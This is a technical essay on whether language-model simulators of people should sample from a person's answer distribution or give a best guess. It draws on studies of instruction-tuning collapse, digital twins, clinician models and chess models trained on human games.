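Counting draws finds a person's most probable idea only if the draws vary as her own answers would. Most researchers who have checked report too little variety, but they have measured two different things: how much answers differ from one person to the next (spread between people), and how much one person's answers would differ if she could face the same question many times (spread within a person). A person's distribution describes only the spread within her.

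A survey that asks everyone once mixes the two. Suppose 100 researchers each choose between A and B. If half of them would always choose A and the other half would always choose B, 50 choose A. If every one of them would decide by tossing a coin, about 50 choose A as well. Asking again separates the cases, since the researchers with fixed habits all repeat their choice and only about half of the coin-tossers do. For numerical answers, the two kinds of spread add up:

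Variance of all answers = variance of people's own averages + average variance within each person

A simulator that predicted each person's average answer exactly would still produce less spread than a survey of the same people, because it would leave out the variance within each person.

### Collapse after instruction tuning

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the spread of repeated answers. They put a set of odds in the prompt, asked GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) for one answer that followed them, and repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1. When the prompt asked for 5 every time, the model complied. On the six targets that required some variety, it gave a single answer in more than 94% of calls. Four of them were:

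| Odds in the prompt | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|
| A 0.70, B 0.30 | A, 100% of calls |
| Three options at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 | the likeliest option, 98% |
| 1 or 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 100% |
| 1 to 5 equally often | one number, 94% |

When Jang and colleagues swapped the odds of A and B, the model switched to B and gave it every time. So the odds affected its output only as they would affect a best-guess simulator's.

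A higher temperature could not fix this. For the model to answer A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30, the two answers' scores must differ by ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The actual difference was 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Sampling divides the difference by the temperature, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Reasoning in steps did not help either. One prompt had the model write a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was at most 0.70. Its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

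Much of the problem comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on five targets. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
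|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not reliable samplers, and the tuned Llama did better than its base on one of the five targets. The base models also got three worked examples that the tuned models did not, which could have explained some of the difference. A further experiment ruled this out by keeping the prompt fixed while gradually moving the Qwen model's weights from the base version to the tuned one. The distance rose from 0.20 to 0.46, and moving the weights a further 25% in the same direction raised it to 0.52. By contrast, a version of the base model given extensive extra training on code sampled slightly better than the base.

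Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's outputs, but it cannot be the whole cause, because Mistral's tuning reportedly did not use it. In a fourth model family, OLMo-2, the distance grew at each of three tuning stages, the first of which was training on example answers.

Newer models differ considerably. On the same five targets, the average distance was 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.29 for GPT-5.4. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 all 200 times, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Neither is among the newest models now, but the difference suggests that a developer can tune a model without making its answers as uniform as Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

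### Repeated answers from one simulated respondent

Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as imaginary Americans, because following odds in a prompt is a different task from imitating someone. They described each persona by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and ran each of 100 persona-question pairs 50 times. The answer never changed in 57 pairs, and in 80 the model gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

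They had no repeated answers from real people to compare, and 57 constant pairs in 100 could be about right for a particular person. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks, which is the rate that would result if 59% of a person's answers were fixed and the other 41% were coin tosses between two options.

It is wrong for these personas, though, because each describes a large group. The persona does not specify which member to imitate, so the model's predictive distribution should cover the whole group's opinions. Jang and colleagues pooled one answer from each of 100 personas and compared the pooled answers with the real survey on 100 questions. The average distance was 0.46. Choosing personas that matched the real respondents' demographics did not reduce it.

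### Describing the answers instead of sampling them

Asking GPT-4o to state the percentages for the American public in a single reply, with no personas, reduced the distance to the survey results from 0.46 to 0.22. On the 25 questions where these stated percentages were least accurate, their distance was 0.34, still below the 0.49 for the pooled answers. The model evidently had information about public opinion that its separate answers did not show.

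Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in earlier models. They asked the models for the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women on politics, culture and books, and extracted the distribution of answers in three ways. The table gives the average distance between these distributions and the groups' real answers.

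| Model | Probabilities of the answer tokens | List of 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Treating every answer as equally likely would have given an error of 0.36, lower than the error from the models' own token probabilities. Rescaling those probabilities with a suitable temperature reduced the error to 0.27 for GPT-4 but only to 0.47 for Llama. Much of GPT-4's error was therefore overconfidence, which a builder with access to the probabilities could correct afterwards.

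A list of answers seems to be another way of describing the distribution, rather than a set of draws from it. When Jang and colleagues requested 20 answers in one reply, the proportions were nearly right for every model they tried. But GPT-4o listed the answers in almost the same order each time, whereas the order of independent draws would vary. When they requested a list with only one entry, the answers collapsed again.

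A builder who needs separate outputs can have the model state the probabilities and use an ordinary random-number generator to pick each answer. When the prompt gave the odds, this reduced GPT-4o's distance from the target to 0.03. For a real person the odds are unknown, and the draws can be no better than the model's estimate of them. These experiments concern groups, so they do not show that a model can estimate one individual's odds accurately. Researchers could test that with only one answer from the person to each question, by applying a proper scoring rule to the model's stated probabilities.

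Jang and colleagues also varied the prompt between calls by reordering the answer options and rewording the question. This lowered the distance on the survey questions from 0.46 to 0.36 and made the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans more realistic. The method is useful for simulating a population, but in a simulator of one researcher it would produce variety from wording changes that might never have affected her. The frequencies of A, B and C would therefore still need checking.

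### Digital twins that miss both targets

A simulator with a detailed record of one person should do better than a persona made of six attributes. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. They put each person's answers into a GPT-4.1 prompt to make a digital twin, then ran 19 new studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a job.

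They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average difference between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the answer scale. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers gave high answers too.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
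| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is slightly below the 0.75 that a program would score by always choosing the midpoint if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. On this measure, hundreds of extra answers gave no significant improvement over demographics. The extra answers did help to tell people apart, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers stayed low. People's own inconsistency limits this correlation, but it can hardly explain a value this small. Even if two answers from the same person to the same question correlated at only 0.25, a simulator that predicted everyone's stable answer would reach a correlation of 0.5, the square root of 0.25.

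The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Good single guesses should vary less than people's answers. Under squared error, the ideal guesses have a standard deviation equal to the people's standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between guesses and answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the guesses should have a fifth of the human standard deviation.

The twins' answers varied too little to work as draws from the human distribution, but they weren't good best guesses either, because they were biased. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from estimating the human mean by asking ten people. A builder who knew the direction of each error could improve the guesses by shifting them all.

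Some of the bias came from the model knowing things that the people did not. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge. They also reproduced the classic finding that people tend to accept a default option, but only in the well-known version of the experiment and not in a new one. A simulator can therefore do well on famous experiments because its training data described the results.

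Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and described performance as modest at best throughout. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, which fits the idea that removing randomness improves a single best guess.

### A person's own consistency as a benchmark

Park and colleagues report better results, measured against how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. In the 2024 version of their study, the simulators' accuracy on the General Social Survey was 85% of the participants' retest agreement. In the 2026 version, accuracy was 72.8% and retest agreement was 79.5%, a ratio of 92%.

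The ratio makes the simulators look closer to people than they are, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer already scored 59.3%, or 75% of the retest figure. A stricter comparison measures improvement over that baseline. The retest figure is 20.2 points above it, and the simulators covered 13.5 of those points, or about two-thirds. Simulators given only demographics covered about a twentieth.

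Retest agreement, which researchers often treat as a ceiling, is more precisely the score of a perfect random draw. If a person's odds of giving each answer stay the same and she does not remember her earlier reply, her second answer is a fresh draw from her own distribution. For the researcher who chooses among A, B and C, two such answers would agree about half the time, while the best guess would be right 58% of the time. A best-guess simulator could therefore score above the supposed ceiling. Retest agreement falls if the person changes her mind between the two interviews and rises if she remembers the first one.

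The published correlations also give a rough idea of how much these simulators vary from one run to the next. To allow for inconsistency on both sides, Park and colleagues use Spearman's correction:

Corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(people's retest correlation × simulators' run-to-run correlation)

On questions with ordered answers, the observed correlation was 0.64, the corrected correlation was 0.74, and the people's retest correlation was 0.76. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.98 between simulator runs, or at least about 0.95 after allowing for rounding. The yes/no questions give a similar result. So simulators built on Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model from September 2026, appear to give nearly the same answers every time, although the people they imitate do not. This is much more like giving a single best guess than sampling from the distribution of a person's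 plausible answers.

The spread between simulated people was more realistic. Simulators given only demographics produced answers with 0.70 times the participants' standard deviation, and those given interviews and surveys reached 0.87. A simulator that gave only each person's stable answer should also reach about 0.87 (√0.76). But the real simulators cannot have reached 0.87 this way, because their answers would then have correlated more strongly with the participants'. A simulated person's view on one subject also predicts her views on others too well. The average correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.21 for the simulators and 0.12 for people.

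Unlike the twins in the study by Peng and colleagues, these simulators matched the person more often (73%) than they matched a simulator with no personal information (64%). The questions may explain part of the difference, because the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and a basis for inferring about four in ten, while Peng and colleagues deliberately used new studies.

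In five economic games with real money, detailed records did not help. The lowest errors came from models that Park and colleagues had fine-tuned on other participants' choices, but those models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. A builder who chose a simulator by average error would therefore have picked one that did not reproduce the spread of human answers.

### Accuracy and spread in the newest models

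*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games, personality questionnaires and related tasks. It ranked the models by how well they predicted individuals and, separately, by how closely their pooled predictions matched the distribution of human answers. The last column of the table is the standard deviation of each model's predictions divided by that of people's answers, averaged over nine tasks.

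| Model | Rank on individuals | Rank on distributions | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Centaur-70B | 18 | 2 | 0.93 |

Centaur is a Llama model that its developers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Its results differ most from those of general models when the models have little information about a person. Given only demographics, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 32.4% of a person's questionnaire answers, and Centaur predicted 24.7%. But Centaur's pooled answers were closer to the human distribution, at a distance of 0.43, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This distance is the average amount by which answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. One would expect a simulator that draws answers at random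 to be somewhat less accurate than one that guesses the most likely answer.

That explanation is incomplete. When the models were given all but one of a person's questionnaire answers and had to predict the missing one, Claude Opus 5 was right 49% of the time and Centaur 36%, and Claude Opus 5 was also closer to the human distribution. When a model has a lot of information about each person, its best guesses vary from person to person, and the spread of those guesses across people becomes more realistic.

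All of this concerns spread between people. A simulator that drew every answer from the population's distribution would have a relative spread of 1, but its answers would contain no information about any particular individual. Fine-tuning results from the same study show how much easier it is to match a population than to predict individuals. When Huang and colleagues trained two general models on behavioural data, scores for distributions improved by 46% to 63% and scores for individuals by 4% to 12%.

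The training objective also affects how closely a simulator matches the human distribution. The benchmark includes four versions of Socrates, a model trained on social-science survey data. Two are built on Llama and two on Qwen, and all four predicted 24% or 25% of the questionnaire answers from demographics. In the Llama pair, the version with ordinary likelihood training was at a distance of 0.55 from the human distribution, while the version with preference training, which raises the probability of one answer relative to another, was at 0.93. The corresponding distances for the Qwen pair were 0.69 and 1.01.

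### Predicting the next choice and running freely

Researchers usually score models like Centaur by their log loss on a participant's next choice, given her real choices so far. A model can score well and still produce unrealistic behaviour when it has to continue from its own output.

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two buttons and presses one of them 95% of the time, independently of her earlier choices. She therefore repeats her previous choice 90.5% of the time. A model that has learned only to repeat the previous choice with that probability has a log loss of 0.31 nats per choice. The correct model has a loss of 0.20 and random guessing has a loss of 0.69, so the copying model looks fairly good.

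When the copying model runs by itself, it behaves differently from her. She nearly always goes back after pressing the wrong button, but the model stays with either button for about ten presses on average before switching. In a long run, it therefore presses each button half the time. Scoring didn't reveal this fault because the model predicted each press from her real earlier choices instead of its own.

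A test of free-running behaviour gives the model only the instructions and its own earlier choices, then compares the complete sequences it produces with people's. Hanna compared simulated and real chess games in this way. The multi-round task in *BehaviorBench* instead gives the model the person's real earlier moves, so Centaur's good match to the human spread there does not show that it would play a whole game realistically.

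Independent tests of Centaur have had mixed results even for single answers. On the task with several rounds, its average error was 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 18 for Claude Opus 5. Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, and these did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1. They suggest the cause could be Centaur's older Llama base, the way they presented the data, or the unfamiliar tasks.

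### Describing an essay or a proof

Stating percentages works for a survey question because the possible answers are already on the page. Nobody can write out a probability for every essay a person might produce. A builder can still use description for the main choice and leave the writing to the model:

1. Ask the model which approaches the researcher might take and how probable each one is.
2. Let a random-number generator pick an approach with those probabilities.
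3. Have the model write the essay or proof that she would write with that approach.

This would restore variety among the approaches but not within each one. If the model has collapsed, fifty essays on approach A could share the same argument, examples and conclusion. The builder can repeat the procedure for later decisions, such as which example to use, each time asking for the probabilities given everything chosen so far. An essay with 20 decisions and three options at each has about 3.5 billion versions, but the builder needs to ask for probabilities only 20 times to draw one. If all the stated probabilities were right, the combined choices would be a true draw. Any choice the builder did not think to ask about would still get the model's usual answer.

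Rare approaches are harder to handle because the model has to generate C before it can give it a probability of 0.02. Asking for a long list may bring up ideas that would hardly ever appear in separate replies, but the list can also end with "something else", which provides no actual proposal if the random-number generator selects it.

A proof raises another difficulty, because choosing an approach is only the start of her work. She might try C and get stuck, or make a mistake in the third step. A model told to prove the result by approach C will try to finish, and it may succeed where she would have failed, much as the digital twins answered factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. That helps a user who wants a proof, but the result is no longer a sample of what she would have produced.

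There is little evidence on open-ended output. Jang and colleagues tested short answers, such as naming the country's most important problem or a city of residence, but not long ones. Depending on the model and the question, 200 calls produced anywhere from almost no variety to nearly the maximum possible. Their measure ignored small details like punctuation but otherwise counted differently worded answers as different, so a model that expressed one idea in many ways would have looked varied.

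For essays and proofs, the stated probabilities may be more useful for testing the simulator than for running it. Without generating any essays, a builder can take problems on which the researcher has already published, ask the simulator for the probability of each approach, and compute the log loss on the approach she took. The model must not have seen the papers in training, or it could recall what she did.

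## When the best guess about a person outperforms the person

A simulator that always gives its best guess is a poor copy of someone whose answers vary, but its answers may be better than hers. This happens when her mistakes vary from one occasion to the next but her good judgment is consistent.

Suppose a researcher must choose a statistical test for each of many experiments. When she understands the data, she picks the right test with probability 0.7 and each of three wrong tests with probability 0.1. A random draw from a simulator with her exact odds is also right 70% of the time. The simulator's best guess is right every time, because the right test is her most likely choice. When she misunderstands the data, she picks one particular wrong test with probability 0.7 and the right one with probability 0.1. The best guess is then always wrong, but she is still right 10% of the time.

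If she understands the data in nine experiments out of ten, the best guess is right 90% of the time and she is right 64% of the time. With these odds, the best guess beats her as long as she understands the data in more than a quarter of the experiments.

Averaging does the same for numerical judgments. Suppose each of her ratings is the sum of a stable opinion and a random error unrelated to the truth. The reliability of her ratings is the correlation between two ratings she would give the same case on different occasions, and their validity is their correlation with the truth. Then:

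Validity of a single rating = validity of her stable opinion × √reliability

If a person's stable opinion has a validity of 0.50 and her ratings have a reliability of 0.64, the ratings have a validity of only 0.40. Recovering her stable opinion from the ratings would bring the validity back to 0.50 without any new information about the cases.

### Models of clinicians

Psychologists tested this idea decades before language models existed. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated the patients from least to most psychotic.

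For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which is the weighted sum of the 11 scores that gives the best guess of that clinician's ratings under squared error. The fitting did not use the patients' diagnoses.

The typical clinician's ratings had a validity of 0.28, and the typical model's had a validity of 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Most of this advantage carried over to new patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the models were more accurate in 79% of the comparisons. When he used only a tenth of the profiles, or 86 patients, they were more accurate in 72%.

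Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distractions lead him to rate the same profile differently on different occasions, whereas a formula always gives it the same rating. But a weighted sum also leaves out anything useful that a clinician sees in a particular combination of scores. So the model wins only if it removes more error than insight. The lens model equation, a standard tool in research on judgment, separates the two effects:

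- Clinician's validity = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)
- Model's validity = G × Re

Here Re is the validity of the best possible weighted sum, G is the correlation between the clinician's weighted sum and the best one, and Rs is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and his own weighted sum. C is the correlation between the part of the ratings and the part of the diagnoses that weighted sums cannot predict. A clinician who departs from his own weighted sum loses G × Re × (1 − Rs), but gains the final term of the first formula if his departures contain useful information.

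Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians for each patient and fitted a model to the averages. Putting his figures into the equation gives:

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from departing from the weighted sum | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Gain from useful departures | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Validity of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

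For the averaged ratings, the model was slightly worse than the people. Averaging had already removed much of the random error, so the model had less to remove, but it still discarded the useful departures.

Goldberg meant the method for situations in which nobody has recorded the outcomes. When patients' actual diagnoses were available, a simple formula derived from them had a validity of 0.44, higher than any clinician or any model of a clinician. People judging research ideas are often in the first situation, because they seldom have a large set of comparable ideas with known results.

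### How general the advantage is

A gain of 0.03 on one task is small. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies with 1,110 such models and 52 tasks, including medical diagnosis, business forecasts and student admissions. On average, the models' validity was 0.07 higher than the people's (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The models did at least as well as the people on about four-fifths of the tasks.

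Experts seemed to benefit less than novices. The average gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so they may not have gained at all. But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems in a smaller set of tasks, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained more than novices (0.22 versus 0.17). The researchers warn that the two analyses are not directly comparable. It is therefore unclear how much a model of an expert would improve on the expert.

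The models did clearly worse on some tasks. When ten clinicians estimated patients' IQ from inkblot tests, their estimates beat the models' by 0.14 and 0.17 on two versions of the task. On four weather-forecasting tasks, the models and the forecasters tied. The lens model equation predicts a tie when people already follow a weighted sum almost exactly, because there is hardly any error to remove.

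In these studies, the person and the model both turned a fixed set of cues into a rating or a prediction. The results are therefore most relevant to a researcher's judgments, such as how likely an experiment is to work or how good a paper is. They are much less relevant to her proposals, because a weighted sum of cues can't produce a new approach to a problem.

### Chess at low temperature

Chess offers a wider choice than a rating scale and has an objective measure of quality. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from the chess website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players with a skill rating below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game without seeing the board or being told the rules.

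The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks the most probable continuation, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

For the weakest group's model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, it also raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. Much of that increase came from large gains in a few positions, which suggests the main benefit was avoiding occasional blunders.

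Zhang and colleagues also prove that lowering the temperature was necessary in their idealised setting. Suppose that k players are equally represented in every position, and that training is perfect. The model's probability for each move is then the average of the players' probabilities. If R(i) is the average quality of player i's moves, the average quality of a random draw from the model is

R(draw) = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)) / k

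An average cannot be higher than the largest number in it, so random draws cannot beat the best player. With only one player, the formula becomes R(draw) = R(1). A perfect simulator that samples from one person's distribution is therefore exactly as good as she is, on average.

Always taking the most probable move can exceed this limit. Suppose every position has 20 legal moves, one of which is best. One player always finds the best move in openings and moves at random in endgames, while another does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player finds the best move 52.5% of the time. The model gives the best move a probability of 0.525 in every position and each other move 0.025. Sampling from these probabilities therefore finds the best move as often as either player does, while taking the most probable move finds it every time.

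The proof depends on the players being equally represented in every position. If the endgame specialist supplied all the endgames in the training data and the opening specialist supplied all the openings, even random draws would be perfect. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this skill selection and distinguishes it from removing errors at low temperature, which works as long as the errors are uncorrelated.

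That condition may explain why the model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble an error-prone 2000 player. They found that moves in common positions varied less in the training data with higher rating limits. This fits their explanation, but they compared only three sets of games. Alternatively, about 1500 may have been the limit for small models that were not given the board position.

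### A best guess about strong players

In later work, a model that took the most probable move also played below the level of strong players. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million Lichess games. Allie takes the players' ratings as input, so a user can choose the strength of the players it imitates. Four versions of Allie and an older chess model played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The table shows the ratings that three of the Allie versions achieved against opponents rated about 2500.

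| How Allie chose its moves | Rating achieved |
|---|---|
| Random draw, set to the opponent's rating | 2136 |
| Most probable move, set to 2500 | 2260 |
| Search through possible continuations | 2528 |

If a model imitated 2500-rated players perfectly, moves sampled from it would perform at about 2500. Allie's sampled moves were more than 350 points weaker, so the model had not fully learned how such players choose their moves. Taking the most probable move instead closed about a third of the gap. A best guess can remove some of the mistakes that a simulator adds, as well as some of the person's own, but it cannot add skill that the simulator has not learned.

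Search closed the rest of the gap. It looks ahead and favours moves that lead to positions from which players in the training data tended to win. Because it uses results as well as people's choices of move, it can avoid a bad move even when that move is the most popular. Allie searched longest where it predicted a person would think longest.

### Many players or one player's moods

The models that surpassed their players in 2024 were imitating many people at once. Taking their most probable move was like holding a vote among those players. If one player always overlooks a certain kind of attack, others who notice it can outvote him. A best guess about that player alone draws only on how he plays at different times, so it would overlook the attack every time.

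In Goldberg's study, replacing a typical clinician with a model of that clinician raised validity from 0.28 to 0.31, while averaging all 29 clinicians on the same task raised it to 0.35. Averaging many people's judgments therefore helped more than removing one person's inconsistency. Neither method removes an error that everyone makes. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges all misjudge the value of a piece of information, a model of their judgments will reproduce the error.

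*Transcendence* also includes a proof for a single player, but it relies on the strong assumption that the player moves completely at random with some probability and otherwise plays the best move. Even if he moves at random 90% of the time, with 20 legal moves he picks the best one with probability 0.145 and each of the others with probability 0.045, so the best move is still the most probable. Real mistakes are seldom spread so evenly. If one bad move looks attractive enough for the player to choose it more often than the best one, the best guess will be the bad move.

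In practice, one person's moods are hard to isolate because models of individuals rely heavily on data from other people. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* needs only 20 of a player's games, whereas an earlier method needed 5,000. It trains a model on many players with long records, then finds the one who most resembles the new player. It then adjusts a short list of numbers that represents the new player and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The adjusted model predicts 53.2% of the player's moves, compared with 51.4% for the general model it started from.

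After the opening, few positions would occur twice in those 20 games, so the model's probabilities for the player's move in a new position must come mostly from how similar players moved in similar positions. If its most probable moves were stronger than her own, the improvement could come from the other players' knowledge rather than from how she plays on her better days.

The same problem arises when a general language model simulates a researcher. The model's best guess at her answer might avoid a mistake that she makes every time, because most other people avoid it. The answer would be better, but it would imitate her less accurately, so a user who wants to know what she would conclude should not treat it as an improvement.

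### What search did to the champions' style

The 2026 study of 16 chess champions comes closest to testing different ways of choosing a move for particular people. Adding search lowered the share of moves that matched the champions' from 45.5% to 26.3%, but it brought the overall patterns of play closer to theirs, reducing the distance from 0.141 to 0.101.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues started from a model of how players at different levels move and adjusted only a list of numbers representing each champion. This raised move-matching only slightly, from 45.0% to 45.5%, but had a larger effect on the distance, which fell from 0.159 to 0.141. The search then ran 100 simulations per position and played the move it had visited most often.

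To measure the distance, the researchers used a program to plot each move as a point on a flat map, based on the board before and after the move. They divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid and compared how often the champion's moves and the model's moves fell into each square. A champion's held-out games averaged a distance of 0.046 from the rest of his games, while the two most similar champions were 0.101 apart. Even with search, the average model was as far from its champion as those two champions were from each other.

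Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing may explain part of the improvement. One way to check is to measure how far each model is from the *other* champions. If adding search to the model of Mikhail Tal brought it equally close to all 16 champions, it would not have become more like Tal.

The study took only one move per position from each model, so it cannot show whether random draws would have matched the champions' patterns better. It also doesn't show whether either version would have beaten the champion it imitated, because it measures resemblance rather than playing strength.

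Search does not always cause such a large fall in move-matching. Allie's move-matching rate was 55.9% with search and 55.7% without it, and search improved the match for players rated 2300 and above. Strong players look ahead themselves, so a model that also looks ahead should be able to predict their moves better. The two studies used different models, players and search settings, and any of these could explain the different effects of search.

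### What removing errors also removes

Taking the most probable output works by discarding whatever the person does less often, including both the blunders and the good moves that a player makes only one time in fifty. Search does not necessarily recover the good moves. In the champions study, the search ignored any move to which the model gave a probability below 0.01, however strong the move was.

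The researcher's three approaches show how this can go unnoticed. Suppose that, across many such problems, approach A works 30% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Drawing an approach at random using her odds of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02 works about 26% of the time, while always using the best guess, A, works 30% of the time. A builder who compared average success would choose the best guess. But on a problem where only C works, a random draw succeeds 2% of the time and the best guess never does. C is drawn so rarely that losing it hardly changes the average, even if the problems that only C can solve are the most important ones.

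The chess results do not show that low temperature can produce new ideas. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say they have evidence only that it removes errors, not that a model can find novel solutions beyond a human expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* likewise says that its framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. A model trained on 1000-rated players can reach 1500 by choosing good moves that those players already find fairly often. Similarly, a simulator of a researcher would reliably avoid her careless mistakes while proposing what she usually proposes.

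## Finding a researcher's best idea among many draws

A perfect simulator of the researcher proposes C only once in fifty draws on average, but a builder can take as many draws as they like. The chance of seeing C at least once in n draws is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 51% for 35 draws and 87% for 100. The argument for looking for a researcher's best idea this way has four premises:

1. The value of research depends on its best result more than on its average one.
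2. A researcher's best idea is often one she would seldom have.
3. Many draws are cheap.
4. Someone or something can tell which draws are good.

If all four are true, a simulator that samples from her distribution does much better than one that gives its best guess. Suppose, as before, that A works on 30% of problems, B on 20% and C on 10%. Suppose also that at most one approach works on each problem, and that a perfect test identifies any draw that works. The table shows how often each simulator solves a problem.

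| Number of draws | Best guess every time | Draws from her distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 26% |
| 2 | 30% | 38% |
| 10 | 30% | 52% |
| 100 | 30% | 59% |

The best guess is better for one draw and worse for two or more. Most of the early gain comes from B. C adds only about 2 percentage points at ten draws and about 9 at 100.

### The best result or the average one

In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue that a firm looking for a new product would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 decent ones, whereas a factory would rather have 100 good units than one exceptional unit and 99 that it has to scrap. They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The quality of the best idea a group ends up with depends on how many ideas it has, how good they are on average, how much their quality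 varies, and how well the group can tell good ideas from bad ones.

Research is often more like product design than manufacturing, since one correct proof makes up for many failed attempts. But failed attempts can take a long time. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, which took 103 hours on average. At that rate, trying 100 ideas would take more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. To avoid spending that time on bad ideas, someone has to recognise them before doing the work.

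Some of a researcher's work depends more on consistent quality than on her best idea. If she cleans a dataset badly, the results may be wrong even if she makes a brilliant decision elsewhere in the project.

### How rare the best idea is

Some evidence suggests that researchers seldom produce their best ideas on request. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 natural language processing researchers $300 each to write up an idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the top five. Thirty-seven of them came up with their idea on the spot. On average, participants ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on before. So even with a reward for quality, researchers asked for one idea gave, on average, one that was close to typical for them.

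This shows that unusually good ideas are rare, but not that they require an unusual approach. If proposals using A, B and C had the same distribution of quality, the best of 100 draws would use approach A 58% of the time. A simulator that always proposed A and varied the details would then find equally good ideas.

C matters when it solves problems that A and B cannot. This is more likely for an old problem than a new one, because the researcher and her colleagues will probably have tried the obvious approaches already. But if she has tried A and B on this problem and they failed, her own distribution should change too, and a simulator that has information about the failures should give C a higher probability.

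### Variety among the draws

The value of extra draws depends on how much they vary in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of ten draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. Suppose a simulator has the same mean as the researcher but 0.6 times her standard deviation. Its best of 100 draws would average 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 of her standard deviations above the mean, which she would reach in about ten draws. The simulator would need about 40,000 draws to match her best of 100.

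A higher average can make up for some of the lost variety. If the narrower simulator's average idea is half a standard deviation better than the researcher's, its best idea is also better when each draws up to five ideas, but the researcher's best is better from six draws onwards.

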